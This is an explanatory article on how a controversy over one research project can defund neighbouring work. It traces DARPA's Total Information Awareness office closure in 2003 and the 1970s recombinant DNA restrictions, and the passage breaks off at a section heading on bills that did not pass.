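# How controversy over one research project can end the funding of a whole portfolio

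## What does it mean for a controversy to defund other research?

In September 2003, the US Congress cut off funding for a disputed counterterrorism project at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for long-shot research. It also ordered the closure of the whole office that ran the project, and allowed only four named lines of the office's work to continue at DARPA (*Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004*, Congressional Record, 2003).

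Collateral cancellation occurs when research that drew no complaint is stopped because of its tie to research that did. The contested project is the project, product or person at the centre of the controversy. Adjacent work is the other work in the same portfolio, a set of projects that share a funder, office, programme or budget line. Claims of collateral cancellation have followed disputes over genetic engineering in the 1970s, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and the study of online misinformation. Some of these claims are better supported than others. Research loses funding every year for routine reasons, and a scientist whose grant ends during someone else's scandal will naturally connect the two. Telling a real case from a coincidence requires some knowledge of how the research is funded.

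### The layers of research money

Federal research money in the United States passes through several layers before it reaches a laboratory. The top layer is the annual appropriations acts, normally twelve, which cover only about a third of federal spending, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process*. Each act is divided into accounts. Defence research received $143.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, including $35.2 billion in a single "Defense-wide" account, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). DARPA shares that account with the Missile Defense Agency, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and 15 other organisations.

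Each account contains dozens of "program elements", which pay for particular activities. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) gives night vision technology and aviation survivability as examples. Each program element contains projects, which contain single research efforts, which in turn fund people through contracts and grants. *Total Information Awareness Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) places the disputed DARPA effort in project CCC-01 of program element 603760E, in the Defense-wide account.

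A budget line is the smallest item that a legislature or funder sees and can raise, cut or delete separately. Its size depends largely on which budget document is used. In an appropriations act, a "line item" usually means an account, or a part of one with its own specific amount, according to the budget glossary of GAO (2005), Congress's audit office. For anything finer, budget officials look to committee reports and agencies' written justifications, which is where GAO locates the "program, project, or activity". The acts that authorised and funded defence research for 2003 did not name the disputed DARPA effort. Congress gives its instructions about single efforts in committee reports, and the Congressional Research Service described those instructions as binding. They are not law, because one of GAO's principles for reading spending statutes is that legislative history is not legislation.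 But an agency has good reason to follow them, because it has to go back to the same committees the next year.

An office is a unit of management and need not match any budget line. The DARPA office ran efforts in three projects under two program elements. Deleting one line would have left some of the office's work untouched, while closing the office affected efforts that shared no budget line.

A decision at a high layer stops everything below it partly for legal reasons. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) explains that an agency that receives no money for an activity generally has no power to pay for it out of funds that Congress gave for something else. A sympathetic manager therefore usually can't use other funds to keep the work going. The other reason is that someone can delete a budget line or shut an office without knowing what is in it. Everything in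 it stops unless someone writes an exception, which requires that a person near the top has heard of the work and thinks it is worth exempting.

When an agency ends only one grant, the account that funds it stays the same size, and the agency can usually spend the money on a different grant. Separability, the degree to which one project can stop without stopping the rest, therefore depends on budgeting as well as on science. Two unrelated experiments may be inseparable because they share a budget. Private funders have fewer layers (a board, a programme budget, a grant), but a board that abandons a programme area also defunds every project in it.

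### Authorisation and appropriation

Most US programmes depend on two kinds of law: an authorisation, which sets up an agency, programme or activity and defines what it may do, and an appropriation, which gives it money, usually for a year. Saturno traces the formal split to rules that the House adopted in 1837 and the Senate in 1850, after House members complained that policy disputes were delaying the funding bills.

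The split between authorisation and appropriation is a procedural rule that Congress made for itself and can ignore. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) counted 1,447 funding authorisations that had expired before fiscal year 2026, and found that 512 of them still received funding that year, $494 billion in all. A lapsed authorisation is therefore poor evidence that a programme has ended. Research is in more danger when Congress leaves a valid authorisation in place but provides no money, or forbids spending on a task that another law requires. The agency then still has a legal duty to do the work but cannot spend money on it.

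The appropriation is the weak point of an office under attack. It has to be renewed every year, and opponents can get what they want by adding a sentence to a very large bill, without repealing anything.

A lapsed authorisation does put funding at some risk. In the House, a member can object from the floor to an unauthorised item in a general spending bill. If the chair upholds the objection, the item is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. The House often waives the rule against unauthorised items in advance. The rule also has an exception for public works already in progress, but House precedents limit it to tangible things such as buildings and roads, and have excluded scientific investigations.

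### How the money stops

The most visible method is to delete a line from the budget. Congress leaves the item out or adds a clause forbidding anyone to spend on it. According to the Congressional Record, one such ban, in 2003, covered any successor programme in any federal department, with an exception for certain foreign intelligence work. Another method is to close the office that manages the research. The people who wrote the contracts and judged the results disperse, and each project must find a new manager willing to take it on, even if its money is formally intact.

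A funding pause is a halt to new or continuing money while officials review a policy, with or without an end date. It can do little harm to a project with cash in hand, but if a project is waiting on its next instalment, a long pause may be hard to tell from a cancellation, since staff leave and samples spoil. Not every pause is caused by a controversy. Since 1 October 2026, US agencies have been running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that continues spending at the previous year's rate until 11 December. It bars new programmes unless Congress has written an exception, as Nonprofit Brief's *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants* (2026) explains. A research programme that failed to start in October may have been held up only by this law.

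An agency can also suspend or terminate individual grants. Existing federal rules allow termination, within the limits of other law, when an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars' worth of awards, often by invoking termination clauses in the grant agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The proposed rule, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), would go further by letting agencies end an award whenever they judged that to be in their own interest. Agencies could also suspend an award for up to 90 days, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion*.

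Congress has temporarily frozen that rule through the same stopgap law, and the freeze also expires on 11 December (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). The American Institute of Biological Sciences is asking scientists to lobby for an extension (*Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, 2026). The National Science Foundation had planned to align its own grantmaking with the proposal but has backed off for now (van Deelen, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*, 2026). The outcome matters for identifying collateral cancellations because the broader the permitted grounds for ending a grant, the less an agency has to reveal about its reasons.

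An award that officials cut for its own content is a target rather than collateral, whether or not they chose well, and many terminated grants fit this description. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records showing that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations across the National Science Foundation. The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut.

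A funder can also end a project by not renewing it, which draws less attention than cancelling it. Most of what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on outside research goes to "noncompeting renewals", the yearly instalments for work already under way, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). Each year, an administrator can let a project lapse without formally cancelling it. This can't happen with grants that the NIH pays in full at the outset, which grew from an estimated 10% of new and competing research project grants in fiscal year 2024 to 22% in 2026.

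Funding can also depend on a review that never happens. In early 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress made funding for the disputed DARPA work conditional on three senior officials delivering a detailed report by 20 May. Such a condition does little harm if the report arrives, but if the officials miss the deadline or nobody appoints the reviewers, the funding stops without anyone having to argue for stopping it. The OMB proposal would impose a similar condition on discretionary grants by requiring senior appointees to check applications against agency priorities and "the national interest" before the agency made an award.

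### A test for collateral cancellation

A cancellation counts as collateral if it meets four conditions:

1. The adjacent work drew no serious complaint of its own.
2. It shared something identifiable with the contested project, such as an office, a budget line, a label, a funder or a legal definition.
3. It stopped.
4. It would probably have continued otherwise.

"Serious" in the first condition has to exclude minor complaints, or no research would meet the condition. A serious complaint is specific to the work, and either comes from someone with influence over the money or rests on evidence that such a person would have to address. It also has to predate the stop, because officials who have just closed an office can usually find something wrong with everything that was in it.

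The second condition rules out explanations that cite only a bad "climate". It requires an identifiable tie, so one can look for similar work that lacked it. The third condition, that the work stopped, is surprisingly hard to apply because projects move to other agencies, change their names or shrink to half their size. Work that continued elsewhere was disrupted, perhaps seriously, but doesn't meet this condition.

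Most claims are weakest on the fourth condition, because nobody can rerun a budget year without the controversy. Useful evidence is therefore indirect, such as a renewal the funder had already approved or a budget request that included the work for the following year. The best evidence is that comparable projects outside the shared office or budget line kept their money.

Any claim that a controversy defunded other research has four rival explanations, and general budget cuts are the most common. The number of awards can fall even when total spending doesn't. The NIH spent its entire budget for outside grants in both 2025 and 2026, yet by AAMC's count it made about 56,600 awards in 2026, some 12% fewer than the roughly 64,000 it made in 2024. Paying for more projects several years in advance leaves less money for others in the same year, whatever their subject. New and competing awards also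 fell by 19% in 2025, then recovered almost completely in 2026, so applicants in 2025 faced worse odds than those in 2026, whether or not related research was controversial.

Weak research may also explain why a project lost its funding. A controversy can give a manager an opportunity to drop work that was already failing, and the manager may not mention the failure when explaining the decision. Even in the DARPA case, the Congressional Research Service listed technical feasibility as a question for Congress, separate from privacy.

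Some grants end during a controversy because their term is up. The NIH's exploratory R21 grants last two years at most, and with tens of thousands of awards in progress, some will end in the week of any given scandal. An expired grant is evidence that the controversy cut off funding only if the grant was otherwise likely to be renewed.

The last rival explanation is opposition to the whole field. If critics wanted all of it gone from the start, the adjacent work was also a target and fails the first condition. In 2003, several members of Congress proposed restrictions on data mining throughout the Defense Department and the new Department of Homeland Security, and on that view a neighbouring data-mining project was a target too. Critics also widen their aims once they start winning, so the date of an objection matters. An objection recorded before the scandal is good evidence against treating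 the loss of the adjacent work as collateral damage. One that surfaces only after the office has closed is much weaker evidence, and may itself be part of how the damage spread.

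## How did a $10 million surveillance project bring down a DARPA office?

The disputed DARPA project of 2003 was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a plan to detect terrorist plots by searching very large collections of records for suspicious patterns. It belonged to the Information Awareness Office, which DARPA created in January 2002 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran the office. He was a risky choice because a court had convicted him of felonies in 1990 over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret sale of missiles to Iran whose proceeds went to rebels in Nicaragua. An appeals court overturned the convictions a year later, but Poindexter still feared that his past would taint TIA, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels*.

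### How the tools were to fit together

DARPA formed much of the office from existing programmes, including translation and crisis-analysis software that dated from the mid-1990s, and added new ones in fiscal year 2003. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) describes how TIA would combine their products into one prototype.

Language software would turn foreign broadcasts, phone calls and documents into searchable English. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, another programme, would pick out the relationships among people, places and events in that text. Genisys, a database project, would let an analyst query many databases without knowing where each one was or how it was organised. The prototype would then compare the results with patterns of activity that researchers had drawn from past and imagined attacks. Genoa II would give analysts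 in different agencies a shared workspace, where they could test theories and set out options for their superiors.

Poindexter wanted analysts to be able to look for the traces terrorists leave when they rent cars, buy plane tickets and apply for visas. The project was controversial because other people do these things too, so a search for a few plotters would cover the records of millions of people. DARPA's own tests used only invented data and intelligence that agencies already held lawfully, but a finished system would have been of little use without real records.

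Many people also doubted that TIA could work. The Congressional Research Service gave the example of a database of a million people, 5,000 of them terrorists. If the software correctly flagged 30% of the terrorists and wrongly flagged 30% of everyone else, it would flag 1,500 terrorists and 298,500 other people. Investigators would have to check 200 people for every terrorist they found. Some computer experts thought even this example was optimistic, and the government had already dismissed 5,000 as too high an estimate of al-Qaeda's members in the country.

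### One label, three budgets

TIA's budget can be counted in at least three ways. For fiscal year 2003, DARPA requested $10 million for the integration project that carried the name. DARPA's budget documents tied TIA to eight efforts, including the integration project, which together came to $110.6 million. The budget for the whole office came to $137.5 million.

Officials gave reporters and congressional staff different figures for TIA. Edward Aldridge, the Pentagon's head of acquisition and technology, told reporters in November 2002 and again the following February that TIA cost $10 million that year. In between, on 27 January 2003, DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told congressional staff that all the money the office managed counted as TIA. By that definition, the $10 million integration project was about 7% of TIA.

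Poindexter had pitched the idea to Tether as a "Manhattan Project" for counterterrorism, and a grand label can help an office grow. Once the TIA name became toxic, covering so many projects with it was a liability, because a senator who wanted to stop TIA could fairly point out that DARPA's own director had put translation software and wargames under that name.

By May 2003 DARPA was trying to narrow the controversy. It renamed Total Information Awareness "Terrorism Information Awareness", explaining that the old name had led some people to imagine dossiers on US citizens. Its report to Congress also listed nine "high-interest" programmes, which would raise serious privacy issues if anyone applied them to Americans' data, in a separate appendix from the office's language, wargaming and disease-surveillance programmes.

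### From the first outcry to the final vote

TIA was never secret, and technology journalists had covered it early on, but the outcry began only in late 2002, when the national press took it up. On 14 November the *New York Times* columnist William Safire attacked the plan as Orwellian and reminded readers of Poindexter's record. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, then barred Poindexter from speaking in public, which left TIA without its chief advocate during its worst months.

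Congress responded in February 2003 with an amendment by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. The Wyden amendment required the report by 20 May and barred the Pentagon from deploying any part of TIA, or handing it to another agency, without specific approval from Congress. It made exceptions for military operations abroad and for foreign intelligence on people who were not US persons, and it allowed research to continue. DARPA delivered its report on the due date, but Wyden wrote back in June that he was still deeply concerned about searches of Americans' private information, according to Mark (2003), in *Senate Moves to Kill TIA Funding*.

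In July the Senate's defence spending bill banned the research as well. Daniel Inouye, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, backed the ban, and its Republican chairman, Ted Stevens, tacitly approved, according to an unnamed source in CBS News' *Senate Targets DoD Spy Program*. The White House asked the Senate to remove the ban. The House had passed its bill on 8 July without a ban, so the decision fell to a conference committee, where members of both chambers settle the differences between their bills.

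James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for online privacy, was a critic of TIA. But he warned in comments to CBS News that a total ban would also affect translation software and tools for sharing intelligence between agencies, which raised few or no privacy concerns.

On 28 July, Wyden and Senator Byron Dorgan of North Dakota revealed that Poindexter's office was also paying for a market in which people could bet on political and military events in the Middle East. The next day, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) announced DARPA's withdrawal from the project. By 31 July, news of Poindexter's resignation was out, and in response *Wyden, Dorgan Continue Call for Closure of "Terrorism Information Awareness" Program* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003) renewed the two senators' demand to close TIA.

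Poindexter submitted his formal resignation letter in August, and his resignation took effect on the 29th. CBS News reported that he hoped Congress would save the less controversial parts of his work. But Wyden said, "I want to close the Poindexter umbrella," according to a *New York Times* passage quoted in *Senators Want Poindexter's Shop Closed* (2003).

The conference committee's agreement of 24 September gave him most of what he wanted. The House approved it that day and the Senate the next, by 95 votes to none, according to Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness*. The bill became law on 30 September.

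### How much did the futures market add?

The Policy Analysis Market was a prediction market in which traders would buy and sell contracts that paid out if an event occurred, and the prices would serve as forecasts. It was part of FutureMAP, a DARPA programme that was older than the Information Awareness Office and had nothing to do with data mining. DARPA began to fund it in 2001 and moved it under Poindexter in 2002, according to *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* by Robin Hanson, a George Mason University professor who worked on the project.

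The designers planned to cover eight countries. Each quarter, traders would forecast every country's military activity, political instability and economic growth, along with US military and financial involvement there. They could also bet on combinations, such as how a withdrawal of US troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in a neighboring country. Traders would stake a few tens of dollars. But the sample screen on the project's website gave the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack as examples, and the senators presented the scheme as betting on terrorism. Hanson says the charge that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks is false, and complains that nobody from Congress asked the team about it before the cancellation.

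The Senate had already begun acting against the office before this scandal. On 17 July, eleven days before the senators' press conference, Mark described the proposed ban. The dispute over TIA did not initially involve the market, but the ban threatened FutureMAP too. Hanson's team had planned a small trial with 100 testers because its funding was uncertain.

The scandal could still affect the House-Senate conference. On 28 July the ban existed only in the Senate's bill, and Wyden and Dorgan wanted it to survive the negotiations, according to Roll Call's *Dorgan, Wyden Decry DOD's Terrorism Futures Market* (2003). Two months later the House gave way. The Senate's negotiators had cited DARPA's missteps over TIA, the futures market, and the news that the airline JetBlue had given a military contractor more than five million customer travel records for an unrelated project, according to Harsha's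 *Congress Acts to Increase Science Funding, Stop TIA* (2003). Wyden told Government Executive that the market gave him additional incentive to keep pressing, which implies that he was already doing so. *Congress to Eliminate "Total Information Awareness"* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003) also describes the controversy as adding to existing worries about the rest of TIA.

The market may have done more to widen the cut than to cause it. The July ban, as CBS News quoted it, covered research on the TIA programme. In September the conferees also closed the office, citing concern about its "activities". That would fit a scandal that had shifted attention from one programme to the people running it. However, Hanson remembers the Senate cutting the whole office's funding before the scandal, which is plausible if senators accepted Tether's definition of TIA. TIA would probably have lost most of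 its DARPA funding even without the market, but after the scandal hardly anyone was willing to defend the office.

### What Congress cut and what it spared

Section 8131 of the spending act banned money for TIA under either of its names, and defined the programme to include its "individual components". Those two words carried the ban past the $10 million integration project to the tools that would have fed it. Read literally, they covered the translation software. The conferees therefore named four efforts that could continue at DARPA:

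- Bio-Event Advanced Leading Indicator Recognition Technology, which looked for early signs of a biological attack in health data
- Rapid Analytic Wargaming, a simulation tool for training and planning
- Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, which modelled the behaviour of particular terrorist groups
- Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages, including two projects named Babylon and Symphony

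The conferees also declared that none of the four was a component of TIA for the purposes of the ban. But three of them had originally been part of TIA, according to the Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003).

All four came from the appendix in which DARPA had put its less sensitive work in May. The only other programmes there were Genoa II and FutureMAP, which DARPA had already cancelled. None of the nine high-interest programmes got an exception. DARPA's late attempt to separate its portfolio seems to have helped, since Congress divided the programmes in almost the same way.

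The Congressional Research Service's breakdown of the fiscal year 2003 request gives a rough idea of the sums involved.

| Budget line | Request ($ million) | Could continue at DARPA? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 35.5 | Yes |
| Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment | 18.5 | Yes |
| Bio-surveillance | 13.5 | Yes |
| Rapid Analytic Wargaming | 4.0 | Yes |
| Total with permission | 71.5 | |
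| Human Identification at a Distance | 14.5 | No |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | 14.0 | No |
| Genisys | 11.0 | No |
| TIA system integration | 10.0 | No |
| Genoa and Genoa II | 7.0 | No |
| Misinformation detection | 6.5 | No |
| DefenseNet (network security) | 3.0 | No |
| Total without permission | 66.0 | |

By this count, slightly more than half of the office's money was in work that Congress spared. The figures are budget requests, not spending, and the budget lines only roughly match the programmes that the conferees named. The translation lines, for instance, include a project that the conferees did not mention. DefenseNet is missing from DARPA's May 2003 list of the office's programmes, so it may have left the office before the closure. The share also depends on the year. For fiscal year 2004, IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead--Long Live TIA* put the spared programmes at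 $51.2 million of a request of about $169 million, or 30%.

Most of the $66.0 million was for projects that had themselves drawn criticism, so it was not a collateral loss. Critics objected directly to TIA, Genisys and link discovery, and the press had ridiculed a human identification project that tried to recognise people by their walk. Those four lines account for $49.5 million. It is less clear whether the other $16.5 million was collateral. DARPA itself had listed misinformation detection among its nine high-interest programmes, and mentioned checking visa applications as one possible use. Genoa II, which helped analysts work together, would be a better candidate for collateral cancellation, but work on it continued.

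Bio-surveillance was spared even though it had raised privacy concerns of its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee had recommended cutting it in 2002, before most of the public had heard of TIA.

### Where the work went

The ban exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, which were funded through the classified intelligence budget. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, February 2004) reported that some of the office's 18 link-discovery projects had survived this way. Steve Aftergood, who followed intelligence agencies' work for the Federation of American Scientists, called the congressional action "a shell game".

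Two years later, National Journal (2006) reported that TIA work had moved to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small body at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters that funded speculative research for the intelligence services. ARDA took over the core TIA prototype, which the contractor Hicks & Associates had been building under a $19 million contract. The prototype was renamed Basketball, and Genoa II became Topsail. A Hicks executive wrote in an email to subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward", and a colleague reminded staff to refer to TIA as terminated. Funding often continued under the same contracts.

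ARDA also kept the experimental network where agencies had tested TIA's tools. By December 2004, the NSA alone had at least 15 connections to it, according to Government Executive.

Not all the surviving projects lasted. Basketball had funding until at least September 2004, and by February 2006 Topsail was closing for lack of money. That month Wyden asked the director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere, and both said they did not know. Yet Wyden had acknowledged in a statement on the day of the 2003 agreement that intelligence agencies could keep using TIA's tools abroad.

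ARDA also provides the closest thing to a control case. In September 2002 it had awarded $64 million in contracts for a similar programme, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, and at least six of the contractors had also worked for Poindexter. Congress left that programme alone, though it differed from Poindexter's work mainly in its name and the office that ran it. This is good evidence that a project's name and office mattered more to its survival than its subject did.

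A transfer could still hurt contractors. Doug Lenat, president of the software company Cycorp, told Sniffen that closing Poindexter's office had left an "enormous seven-figure deficit" in the company's budget.

The controversy did limited damage to other parts of DARPA. In early 2004 the agency cancelled LifeLog, a planned digital diary of everything a person said and did. LifeLog had drawn much criticism of its own, but Lee Tien of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, thought the agency had become "pretty gun-shy" after TIA, according to *LifeLog Dead* (2004). Related DARPA work on software assistants went ahead. The conferees also restored most of the money that the Senate had cut from a programme to help soldiers go without sleep, according to *House Agrees to DARPA Cuts*.

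### The loss of the privacy research

Poindexter's office had also been funding research into how to search private records without exposing the people in them. The best-known piece was the "privacy appliance", under development at PARC, a research centre in California. It would have been a separate, independently controlled device between the analyst and the database. It would run the analyst's queries against the private records and return only summaries without identities. To see a name, the analyst would need further authority. The device would also block combinations of queries that could identify an ordinary citizen, and keep a log that nobody could alter.

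This work did not survive the move. PARC's project was an "attendant casualty" of the decision to stop TIA's funding, according to the National Research Council's review, *The Total/Terrorist Information Awareness Program* (National Academies, 2008). ARDA discontinued the wider privacy programme and abandoned the plan for permanent audit trails, Government Executive reported. Congress took away the money at DARPA, and ARDA chose not to replace it. The wording of the exception may have made that choice easier, since it listed tools for processing, analysis and collaboration but not privacy.

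By the test of the previous section, Genisys Privacy Protection is the clearest collateral cancellation in the case. A technical panel that advised DARPA had asked for more of this research. The project shared an office and a label with TIA, and apparently a budget line too, because DARPA's figures for Genisys ($7.0 million) and Genisys Privacy Protection ($3.9 million) add up to almost exactly the $11.0 million that the Congressional Research Service listed under Genisys alone. The project would probably have continued otherwise, since DARPA had budgeted $4.0 million for 2004 and $5.9 million for 2005 and planned to finish it in 2007.

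The lost programme was still research, though, and had not produced a working safeguard. The National Research Council pointed out that the designs left hard questions open. Data that are safe to release from two separate databases may identify people once merged, and hiding individuals in groups does not protect them from an authorised user who asks for exactly matched files.

### Was Congress right to close the office?

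The critics had a good case. The Inspector General found that DARPA could have done more to guard against government abuse of the technology, and that the Pentagon had set up oversight boards only after Congress and the public began asking questions. DARPA had not done a privacy impact assessment, a standard review of how a system will handle personal information. The agency's director objected that the law did not require one for this research, which was true, but the auditors thought it would have been prudent. The three main contracts for building TIA included no work on privacy.

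Congress also had a practical reason to ban the components. The integration project was only the last step. If Congress had cut only its $10 million, DARPA would have kept the database, link-discovery and identification tools and could have combined them again under another name. The later history of Basketball and Topsail makes that worry look reasonable. Wyden and Dorgan also thought the futures market showed that the office's judgement was at fault, not just one of its projects. After Poindexter resigned, Dorgan said the issue had been "preposterous ideas" and not the man.

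Others wanted Congress to restrict the use of the technology but not the research. The Computing Research Association, which represents computer scientists, had criticised TIA as a threat to civil liberties. But according to Harsha, it told the negotiators that a ban might be appropriate for deployment but not for research, because the same methods could detect fraud or predict the failure of safety-critical parts. From the other political direction, Rosenzweig, Scardaville and Nguyen (2003) argued in *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* that Congress should not cut off a potentially valuable tool before the research was finished.

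The National Research Council's review sided mostly with this second group. It called the programme a political "debacle" and said DARPA should have analysed the policy questions much more fully at the start. But it also concluded that Congress had driven data mining out of public view, freed it from earlier legal restrictions and blocked the privacy research. The point about restrictions is too strong, at least for the tools that moved. Section 8131 still limited their deployment to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who were not US citizens. But the public scrutiny that might have shown whether agencies obeyed these limits was gone. David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, one of TIA's leading opponents, had already told IEEE Spectrum in 2003 that closing the office was "a positive first step" but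 would drive the government's data mining underground.

The reasons for stopping TIA and its surveillance tools do not apply to the privacy work. The conferees wrote four exceptions for research at DARPA, and a fifth, for privacy protection, would have cost about $4 million in the first year.

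## Did the recombinant DNA dispute cost other biology its funding?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In the early 1970s, researchers in California found an enzyme that cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which attach to any other DNA that the same enzyme has cut. This let them splice an animal's gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign gene every time it divided. By 1974 they had done this with DNA from a toad.

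The method gave biologists a way to study almost any gene, and perhaps to make human hormones in bacteria. But *E. coli* swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, and some of the scientists using the method began to worry about what they might release. The resulting dispute lasted for the rest of the decade. It delayed experiments and made laboratories pay for new safety facilities, but it seems to have cost neighbouring fields little or no funding.

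### What the Berg letter asked scientists to stop

The dispute began with one experiment that Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned in 1971. She wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course, the instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg to demand that the laboratory drop it, according to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The laboratory dropped the experiment. Two years later, Time's *Doomsday* reported, Berg was shocked to learn that other scientists were planning the same kind of experiment.

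In July 1974 a committee under Berg published an open letter in *Science*, which scientists now call the Berg letter. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked researchers everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- Type 1: making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those strains did not already have it
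- Type 2: joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself

The letter asked scientists to weigh carefully a third group of experiments, which put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but did not ask them to defer these. It requested no limits on the rest of molecular biology, including tumour-virus research that involved no splicing. The committee admitted that it was judging potential risks with little data, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

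Type 2 covered any segment of any animal virus, so it included harmless work. *Nature* accidentally dropped a word when it printed the letter, and the British plasmid researcher Ephraim Anderson took it as a ban on his long-standing research, according to Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH for most of the dispute (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Other scientists went along willingly. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama gave up Type 1 experiments already under way and argued for tighter restrictions.

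The pause was voluntary, but scientists observed it universally, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It lasted about seven months.

### From a pause to graded rules

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. After three days of argument they agreed that most experiments could go ahead with safeguards that matched the estimated risk, and that a few should still wait. The next day, a new NIH advisory committee adopted their provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

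The most disputed restrictions concerned "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers splice in random fragments of an organism's genome. Most fragments would probably be harmless, but nobody could say in advance which ones. One working group put all these experiments in its highest hazard class, which dismayed researchers who would have had to do them in scarce high-containment laboratories.

The NIH issued its own guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. *Current Opinion* (1976), by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who wanted stricter controls, describes the top two. P3 required controlled access and negative air pressure, so that air would flow into the laboratory, not out. P4 added airlocks, showers, a change of clothes and treatment of waste and air. The guidelines also called for biological containment,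 which meant using bacteria and viruses unlikely to spread to people.

These rules were stricter than the Asilomar agreement in several respects. They prohibited more experiments and banned the release of recombinant organisms into the environment. Fredrickson issued them before the NIH had finished its environmental impact statement, and told the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977) that this gave the public better protection than leaving the Asilomar rules in force. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead attributes the decision to Fredrickson's view that letting the research proceed was most urgent.

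The rules could delay a project over a technicality. Early in 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH's advisory committee had provisionally approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and repeated the work with a plasmid that the NIH certified in April. The laboratory announced its success on 23 May. Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that the second plasmid was technically inferior to the first and less safe.

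Fredrickson conceded to the House subcommittee that the guidelines imposed a "rather inhibited pace" on everyone subject to them. The NIH did not substantially relax the restrictions until the end of 1978. Researchers therefore waited more than four years after the Berg letter to run some experiments.

### The Cambridge moratorium

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the middle of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several of its biologists objected, a local newspaper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard", and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings. On 7 July 1976 the city council voted five to four for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

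Accounts differ on what the moratorium covered. Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025) describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. But Science for the People reported at the time that the moratorium applied only to P3 and P4 experiments, and complained that lower-risk work was continuing at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group is probably right, because it followed the hearings closely and the exemption for lower-risk work was one of its main grievances.

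The council also appointed a review board of local residents, none of whom did recombinant DNA research. In its January 1977 report, the board recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH guidelines, with extra local restrictions and health monitoring. The board wrote that, because of its members' varied backgrounds, the fear that universities would lose research money or staff had played no part in its deliberations. Early in 1977 the council put the recommendations into law, banned P4 work and ended the moratorium.

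The lack of a laboratory delayed Harvard longer than the moratorium did. MIT already had a P3 facility, but Harvard's biologists had to look for bench space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York or further away until their own facility was ready. City inspectors were still examining the new laboratory in October 1978, more than two years after Harvard had announced it. By then the NIH had proposed looser rules, and Harvard's time and money "may all have been in vain", according to the Crimson's *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed* (1978).

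Several researchers took their work elsewhere. Tom Maniatis, a young Harvard professor, moved to Cold Spring Harbor because of the controversy and later developed important techniques for isolating genes, Gizmodo reported. Walter Gilbert, also at Harvard, did crucial gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. David Baltimore of MIT complained to the provost that the city of Cambridge forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. The dispute hindered these scientists, but most of the work went ahead.

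### The bills that did not pass

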